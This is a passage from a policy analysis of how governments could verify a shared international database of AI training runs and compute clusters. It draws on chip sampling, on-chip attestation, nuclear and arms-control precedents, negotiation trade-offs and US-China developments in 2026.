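The formula becomes useful again if inspectors sample from the chipmakers' sales records instead. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. In the country where 50,000 of the 500,000 delivered chips are unexplained, 29 requests would give a 95 per cent chance of selecting at least one unexplained chip. A single missing chip would prove little, since the owner might have lost or resold it, but several from the same buyer would justify an investigation. The method can't find chips that aren't in the sales records.

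Aarne and Petrie propose random visits to check that registered owners still have their chips. They apply the same sampling formula to the manufacture of security devices. If testers examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one sabotaged device in a batch that contains 1,000 of them.

### People who know

A large cluster needs builders, technicians and engineers, any of whom might talk. If 300 people knew about a hidden cluster and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. But these chances are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, tell most of them very little and threaten the rest.

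Baker and colleagues consider it unclear whether whistleblower programmes would work, although such programmes are simple and have precedents. Whistleblowers are probably a greater risk to a company hiding a cluster from its own government than to a state hiding one from other states. Interviews with staff have the same weakness, since they work only if the people helping to hide the cluster lie unconvincingly.

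National intelligence services will look for hidden clusters whether or not the database's rules provide for it. They might notice that well-known AI researchers have stopped publishing, or investigate a front company that buys cooling equipment. Other members may find it hard to act on what a service finds, because a service that accuses a rival will rarely show its evidence.

### Chips that attest to their own use

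Chips could in principle supply much of this information themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against cheating because they are meant for finding faults and the chip's own software can access them. A more secure version would sign its count with a secret key stored in the hardware, so nobody could alter the figure unnoticed.

Location is easier to confirm. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than a million dollars over several years. An owner couldn't secretly move the chip from Norway to Malaysia, but the method doesn't reveal what the chip computes.

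Another approach puts the checking equipment next to the chip. The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" in Aarne and Petrie's paper is a separate processor in a sealed case that monitors the chip and can produce signed records of its work. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to install on existing chips in less than two years. Devices on the network cables could also record short codes for all the data that passes between chips, and inspectors could later compare these codes with what the owner declared.

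All these features need protection against the chip's owner, who may be a government with excellent laboratories. Ansari argues that a seal does not have to be unbreakable if breaking it leaves traces that inspectors can find. A state could open and alter a few chips but would struggle to do so with thousands. Sabotage at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect a whole production run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so a rival would have trouble trusting a new feature inside one.

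### What the studies conclude about readiness

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in theory check compliance by itself:

- security features built into chips;
- devices that record traffic between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The three layers that depend on people could start with relatively little preparation. The three technical layers would probably be fairly easy to evade until researchers solve a long list of problems. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

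Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Governments could let inspectors into their data centres instead of waiting for better chips, though they may find inspectors harder to accept.

Harack and colleagues are the most optimistic about timing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take several years to spread. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Without the political will for a serious effort, they expect AI computations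 to remain largely unverifiable.

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters on chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches still require research. Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. By then more countries may be making advanced chips, and the few governments that could now insist on such features would have less influence. Physical inspection is an exception because it suits treaties and needs no new technology. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements of the literature, made without a panel of experts.

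The broad agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's paper and Harack's, Aaron Scher co-wrote two of the four, and Ansari relies heavily on earlier work by several of the same researchers.

The studies also address a harder problem than verifying a joint database. Baker and colleagues want to check compliance with rules on models, data and code, while a summary record contains little more than names, places, dates and sizes. Inspectors can already check most of those details on site or against billing records, sales records and electricity meters. The research gap matters mainly for runs on a developer's own cluster, where no outside company knows the total compute used, and for rivals who won't admit inspectors. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States under its former executive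 order, and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from companies and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors learnt in Iraq that a country's records can be accurate but incomplete. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, mostly at a research centre at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. Helped by information from a defector, they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not visited.

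The declared records had been largely correct, and more frequent checks of the same material would not have exposed the programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of certain equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours', and swab surfaces for traces of undeclared material.

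More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary. Iran applied it provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021, which left the inspectors with far less access to places outside its declared facilities.

As an illustration, a similar protocol for compute could make members declare large purchases of chips and cooling equipment, every large grid connection, and all the buildings on a data-centre site. Inspectors could then ask why a warehouse beside a declared cluster needs 40 megawatts. They would lack one of the nuclear protocol's best tools, the ability to find uranium particles years later, because an owner can remove a rack of chips without leaving a similar trace.

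### New START

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows how well a shared database can work when both sides can check it. The treaty took effect in February 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and heavy bombers and their locations. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side notified the other when it moved one or took it out of service.

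Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so declaring a false number for any of them was risky. The identifiers also made it harder to show the same missile at two bases. Satellites provided a separate check, because silos, submarines and bombers are difficult to hide.

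The cluster numbers suggested earlier and chip serial numbers could serve the same purpose in a compute database. If an owner moved 20,000 chips into a half-empty building before a visit, inspectors who noted some serial numbers might find the same chips listed at another site. But New START covered a few hundred large objects on each side, and AI chips are small, numerous and much easier to move.

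Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. For the last three years before the treaty expired in February 2026, each side had only old lists and its own intelligence to go on. Old lists of missiles stay useful for some time because missiles remain in service for decades, but a list of AI clusters would be badly out of date after three years.

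### Exemptions and non-members

A state could use a military exemption to account for chips it can't otherwise explain. In the chip account above, the government could claim that 45,000 of the 50,000 unexplained chips belonged to the army, and its partners could hardly check. As a safeguard, each member could deposit a sealed figure for its exempt chips at the start of the year. If the account later showed a gap, the government would open the deposit and could not raise the figure to cover the gap, though it could still have exaggerated the figure from the start.

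Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that inspectors can visit them. They also want research on data centres built in containers, which inspectors could examine before an army moved them to an undisclosed place. Neither idea would help with a commercial developer that trains on an army's cluster. The members could require the developer to declare the run if it later sold the model to civilians, but by then the training would be over.

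Non-member countries leave larger gaps because their companies file nothing. If Larkfield had done half of its split run in a non-member country, A would find only the other half. Members could require their cloud companies to report on data centres they run abroad, which would cover some clusters in non-member countries.

Sales records also help in estimating a non-member's capacity. If chip makers in member countries have delivered 80,000 chips to a non-member that makes none itself, that figure gives a rough upper limit on its capacity. Smuggling would make the limit too low. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. That could work for a small state that imports all its chips, but not for China, which makes its own and would be the most important non-member.

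### What unverified declarations are good for

A database without inspections would still help agencies deal with companies that make mistakes, misunderstand the rules or conceal a run from only one government. The Toronto company's undeclared run was discovered because the provider in Norway had no reason to lie. Most of the split-run examples also depend only on providers reporting honestly.

Declarations also make later checks more informative. Once owners have to register their clusters, a satellite image of an unregistered one is grounds for writing to the owner. If the law makes false filing an offence, prosecutors can also use a false figure as evidence against the company that filed it. Without a duty to report, hiding a training run might not be illegal.

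States have accepted arrangements without verification before, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. Harack and colleagues explain that this was partly because the great powers thought secret violations unlikely to threaten them seriously. Members instead exchange information to build confidence. The same states waited decades to ban chemical weapons, until they had worked out how to verify a ban. A database that only records training is closer to the biological case, since a member that files honestly doesn't have to give up any training. If members used the database to enforce a limit on training, a member that filed false records could get ahead of the honest ones, so they would need much stronger checks.

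Without such checks, an official can't treat an empty search result as evidence that a company or country has trained nothing. The system could make this clear by showing, next to "no match", which countries don't report, which sites are exempt and when inspectors last visited the other sites.

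## How such an arrangement could be negotiated

A government that joins a joint database hands over the records of its own companies in return for a chance to learn about runs abroad. It should join if

value of what it learns + other gains > cost of compliance + added chance of a leak × damage from a leak

Other gains might include easier access to chips or a say in the rules. Only the added chance of a leak from sharing counts, because the country's own register could leak even if it shared nothing. This condition is illustrative, and nobody has estimated its terms for compute records.

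Suppose that access to foreign records and other benefits are worth $20 million a year to a country with one large developer, that compliance costs $8 million a year, and that a leak would do $200 million of damage. The country should join only if sharing adds less than 6 percentage points to the annual chance of a leak. If seven partners all hold copies of its records, and each has a 2 per cent annual chance of a breach, the added chance is about 13 percentage points and the country should stay out. With match-only queries, the added chance might be 1 percentage point. Compliance and expected leak damage would then total $10 million a year, so the country should join even if the less detailed answers reduced its benefits to $15 million.

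The value of joining also depends on who else has joined. Canada would learn nothing about training in the United States from the records of five small countries, so each government may wait for the others even if all of them would gain if they all joined. Interests conflict within each country too, because the agency gets the foreign records while the companies bear most of the damage from a leak. The companies will probably lobby harder.

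### When monitoring exposes weakness

Rival states also have to consider what an honest record reveals about their strength. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep arming when an agreement would save both sides money. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the explanation, since a state could let inspectors in. States also have reason to fear inspections, because an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

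In a simplified version of their model, which ignores the discounting of future gains, monitoring deters a state from arming secretly if

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that the secret programme succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded. R is the reward the state loses when the others find out, G is its gain from success, and c is the programme's cost. If s is 10 per cent, R is 10, G is 60 and c is 1, then d has to be at least 44 per cent to deter the programme. If the state can't safely allow inspections that thorough, there will be no agreement.

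Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed how weak those forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, because spies and reporters could see them being built and inspectors weren't needed.

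Better procedures can sometimes allow inspectors to verify compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. The Americans had devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

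The cases fit the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose them and had only limited access to internal Soviet discussions.

Summary records seem to avoid most of the risk that monitoring will expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be safer at civilian sites that hold few other secrets, in countries with a free press, and most large clusters in Europe and North America fit that description. A cluster is a little like a battleship, since it takes a long time to build and satellites can see it. A training run is more like a 1930s aircraft factory, which could switch from civilian to military work with little outward sign. Members would therefore give away less by sharing lists of clusters than lists of runs.

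But an almost empty register also reveals a country's weakness. A government that has promised its allies a powerful national AI industry may not want them to see that its companies have no large training run under way. China's total would help Washington judge whether its chip controls are working.

Summary records are safer partly because they reveal less cheating. If members later decided to limit training, they would need closer monitoring, which would bring back the risks that summary records reduce.

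### Agreements between allies

Two friendly governments could exchange records without founding an organisation. For example, Norway might show Canada its records of finished training runs but not planned ones, and make a different arrangement with Japan. Even an agreement between two countries takes time. The United States and the United Kingdom signed one in 2019 that lets investigators in each country request data directly from companies in the other, and it took effect only in 2022.

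The drawback of separate agreements is that they produce separate forms and definitions. Also, if a training run were split between two countries and Canada had an agreement with only one of them, it would miss the part of the run in the other country.

Bilateral deals can lead to a multilateral arrangement, as they did in tax reporting. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on certain American income unless they reported their American customers. More than a hundred governments made agreements with the United States to spare their banks, and other countries then built the OECD's common reporting standard on the same idea. The United States never joined the standard, because it was already getting the data it wanted. It could likewise stay out of a joint compute database if bilateral deals already gave it the data it wanted.

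### A standards body with peer review

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations against money laundering, although the recommendations are not a treaty. Officials from other countries review each country's laws and judge whether they work in practice. Countries with serious gaps go on a public "grey list" until they fix them, and the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, go on a "black list".

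Gray-listing hurts a country because banks and investors respond to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that gray-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. The United Arab Emirates, listed in March 2022, tightened its controls and came off the list in February 2024.

A body for compute modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) could set a common form for national registers and check whether each register matches the underlying invoices and electricity bills. It could start with a few governments and extend its standards to others without needing a treaty ratified by parliaments. The FATF doesn't run the exchange of financial records, so members of a similar body for compute would still need a separate system to share their records.

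Listing countries with poor registers would probably not hurt them in the compute market. A bank avoids a grey-listed country because its own regulator may punish it for carelessness, but a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny might use the list to choose where to train. Reviews would also have to be much more frequent than the FATF's, which now happen about every six years. If the compute used for notable models kept growing fourfold each year, it would increase about 4,000-fold in that time.

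### A club with chips as the reward

Making access to chips conditional on listing clusters and training runs could provide the enforcement that the database otherwise lacks. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

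After some years, a country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. Most international rules are hard to enforce because states have to act together against a violator. This requirement would make enforcement the default, so states would have to act together to exempt a violator.

Poorer countries could join cheaply because the organisation would offer to monitor companies for them. Elsewhere, national regulators would do the monitoring, so a government with leading developers wouldn't have to admit foreign officials to the developers' offices. The import ban looks impractical because a customs officer can't tell which AI system helped to design a washing machine. Chips are easier to stop at a border. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips.

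The United States has shown that it can attach conditions to chips by itself. In mid-November 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies can rent chips they can't buy, and the rule is meant to close this gap, which also prompted Egan and Heim's proposal.

According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a company with headquarters in China or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export law. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a conversion of this limit to about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would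 take more than a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the limit is low enough to cover any Chinese customer the database would list.

The rule also requires suppliers to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted companies own or control the customers. If the data centre won't provide these records, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A provider in Norway may therefore have to tell its American supplier who owns its customers, while the Canadian agency doesn't receive that information.

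Members of a club would share this information and get something in return. But they would have to trust the United States to keep its promises. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a scheme that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration never enforced it, and a November rule formally repealed it. A club that supplies chips also has little to offer China, which makes its own, and it will appeal less to other countries as more of them learn to make advanced chips.

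### A consortium open to all

Behrens and colleagues propose a G7-backed consortium that would start with a group of rich democracies and let any state join and help govern it. They argue that countries can't act coherently on global risks without China, and suggest working through the G20, which includes China and India. Countries without leading developers would probably see a body in which they have a vote as more legitimate than an American chip rule.

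The G7 includes the United States, whose present government opposes international bodies of this kind. Open membership would also make the early members more cautious. If China could join in the third year, companies would resist filing planned runs in the first. The consortium could let new members see only records filed after they joined, but that would do little for American and Japanese companies that keep filing, because China could see their later records.

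### A core of the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, with its limit of sixteen H100s, is the proposal closest to the opposite extreme. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first two members. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, which would have made DeepSeek's R1 illegal at about 4 × 10²⁴, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²².

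A council of two can change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other state to follow the two leading powers, and they think neither power can stop alone. A pause by the United States might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both powers without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

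Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since each power would assume the other was hiding chips. This objection is weaker against a database that only records training. The draft would also begin with confidence-building and transparency measures before imposing any limits, and a common record could be one of those measures. Other countries might accept the arrangement less readily than Scher and colleagues expect, because their companies' records would go to a council on which they have no seat.

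The most promising way to start a database that only records training is probably a small exchange among allies, with a common form that anyone can adopt. Peer review would follow once there are registers to check. Chips could help attract other countries later. The main weakness is that this approach leaves China out for years.

### Who would want what

All these routes lead to similar negotiations over the text. No government appears to have published a position on the clauses below, so the preferences are inferred from each side's interests, and the compromises are illustrative.

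| Clause | Who would probably want what | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The EU wants runs above 10²⁵ operations; small agencies want fewer records | Record at the lower figure, and let each agency search above its own |
| Military exemption | The United States and China want a broad one; states with few military clusters want a narrow one | Exempt the sites, but deposit a sealed yearly total |
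| Host | China objects to an American host, and the United States to a Chinese one | National registers, with a small office in a third country |
| Costs | Small states want payment by share of compute; the United States wants a ceiling | Payment by share, with a ceiling |
| Use limits | Host states want no use in trade disputes; Washington may want to enforce chip controls | A list of agencies and permitted purposes |
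| Suspension | Small states want the same rule for all; large ones want a veto | A vote without the accused member |
| Exit | Wary states want to leave quickly and have their data deleted; the others want long notice | A year's notice, and deletion except in open cases |

The clause on costs is mostly symbolic because the sums are small. If the office cost $20 million a year and members paid in proportion to their share of the world's compute, the United States, with about 75 per cent, would owe $15 million. If its share were capped at 22 per cent, as it is for the United Nations' regular budget, it would owe $4.4 million. The other members could easily cover the $10.6 million difference if that kept American records in the system.

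The military exemption matters much more, and making it too narrow could prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar choice in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman reply that Iran might have refused a deal that opened its bases, because inspectors could have identified targets for a future war.

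The notice period for withdrawal has to be longer than a training run. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw with three months' notice, which is slightly less than the 100 days of the Narvik run. Under the same terms, a state could announce its withdrawal from the database as such a run began and no longer have to submit a record when it ended. A year's notice would cover the run and leave time for questions, provided the state honoured it.

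### What followed the September dialogue

At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, and on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share.

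On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Days later, the US government issued the rule on remote access to chips.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports. News accounts of the summit don't appear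 to mention a separate working session of the dialogue, though there may have been a private one.

None of this involves exchanging records of training. The statement on military AI concerns how armies use it, and a state could comply while refusing to list a single military cluster. The incident channel is more relevant because setting it up involves two steps that a database would also need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

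Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, is more pessimistic in the same article. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The outcome of the Shenzhen meeting was largely consistent with his view.

### Positions in December 2026

The United States is the hardest country to recruit and the most valuable. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected any global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. At home, his administration relies largely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. NDTV Profit and the Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and legally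 unenforceable. Its reported terms don't include sharing records of training runs with other governments.

The rule on remote access shows that the US government wants to know who rents chips abroad. The government could present an exchange of records between allies as help with export controls instead of global regulation, though that would worry the allies who want to keep the records out of trade disputes. The government is also divided. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the announcement, unusually, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The law firm also questions whether the export-control office has the power to regulate remote access, since the office had previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its rules.

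China speaks more warmly of cooperation. In September it called dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, while his ministries opposed the new chip rule. China doesn't object to international bodies as such, since in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

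The chip rule nevertheless gives China a strong reason to stay out of a joint database. American officials who saw a record of a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia would know which data centre to investigate. China would probably demand a ban on using records to enforce export controls, and the United States would probably refuse.

The European Union has more to gain than to lose, because it has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and would receive many more records than it supplied. The Commission could already share its notices of large models, but it has no equivalent list of clusters. The EU would also insist on data-protection terms, as it did for payment data.

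States with data centres but no frontier developer, such as Malaysia, have less reason to join. They would pay to collect records that mostly help other governments supervise other countries' companies. Malaysia may soon have part of a register anyway. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

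The November rule could make membership more attractive to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which now need American licences for advanced chips. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, so the American government may learn more about some data centres in Malaysia than the Malaysian government knows. Malaysia would have a reason to join a database that gave it the same information or counted towards a licence.

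AI laboratories disagree about how much regulation they want. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needs to "pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI also called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

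A company that supports regulation in general may still refuse to let foreign agencies see its training plans. Companies would probably prefer one form to eight different national ones, and would most strongly oppose having to file before a run is finished. Compute providers also worry that customers will move to countries outside the system.

### A possible sequence

The negotiations could start with steps that require little of the parties and add others as trust grows. The sequence and dates below are illustrative.

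In 2027, six to eight allied countries agree on a common form, including its fields, the number format for measuring chip speed, and the identification numbers for companies. They don't exchange any records at this stage, so sharing can't cause a leak. The stage could stall domestically because the form is useless without a law requiring companies to fill it in, and the United States would probably need an act of Congress. The other countries could go ahead and leave room to add American records later, but the system would detect much less without them.

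From 2029, the members would run match-only queries on finished runs once a quarter. Several could take part without new treaties, as financial intelligence units do. The danger at this stage would be that finance ministries question the cost, because most queries will find no undeclared runs if developers are honest or if dishonest ones train elsewhere. The members could test the system by planting ten invented runs in one another's registers. If the queries found only four, officials would know that the system was missing runs that were there to find.

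Next, the group admits countries that host data centres and begins peer reviews. New members might want chips, money or technical help in return, and only the United States could offer many chips. If the United States preferred to control chips through its own licences, the group might remain limited to rich countries, whose developers could still train models in Malaysia without the runs being recorded in the database.

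A treaty would come last, perhaps in the mid-2030s. It would name the operator, fix the permitted uses and set the terms of suspension and exit. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present would have to approve it. Both houses of Congress could instead approve the agreement as an ordinary law, which would take fewer votes, but a later Congress could repeal that law. If the match-only system worked well, the members might keep it and do without a treaty.

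This timetable may be too slow for AI, but it is not unusually slow for diplomacy. Governments took seven years to get from the American tax law of 2010 to the first exchanges of tax data under the common standard in 2017. A serious AI accident might speed up the process, but it might equally lead governments to impose their own emergency controls, leaving no time to agree on a common reporting form.

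The United States and China could meanwhile work on a separate track, starting with the incident channel and a shared definition of a large training run. They could later deposit sealed lists of commercial clusters without opening them. The consultant George Chen suggests in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two governments may want to build trust on easier subjects, such as farm exports, before they turn to AI and chips. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so they have little time for that before the next dispute could interrupt them.
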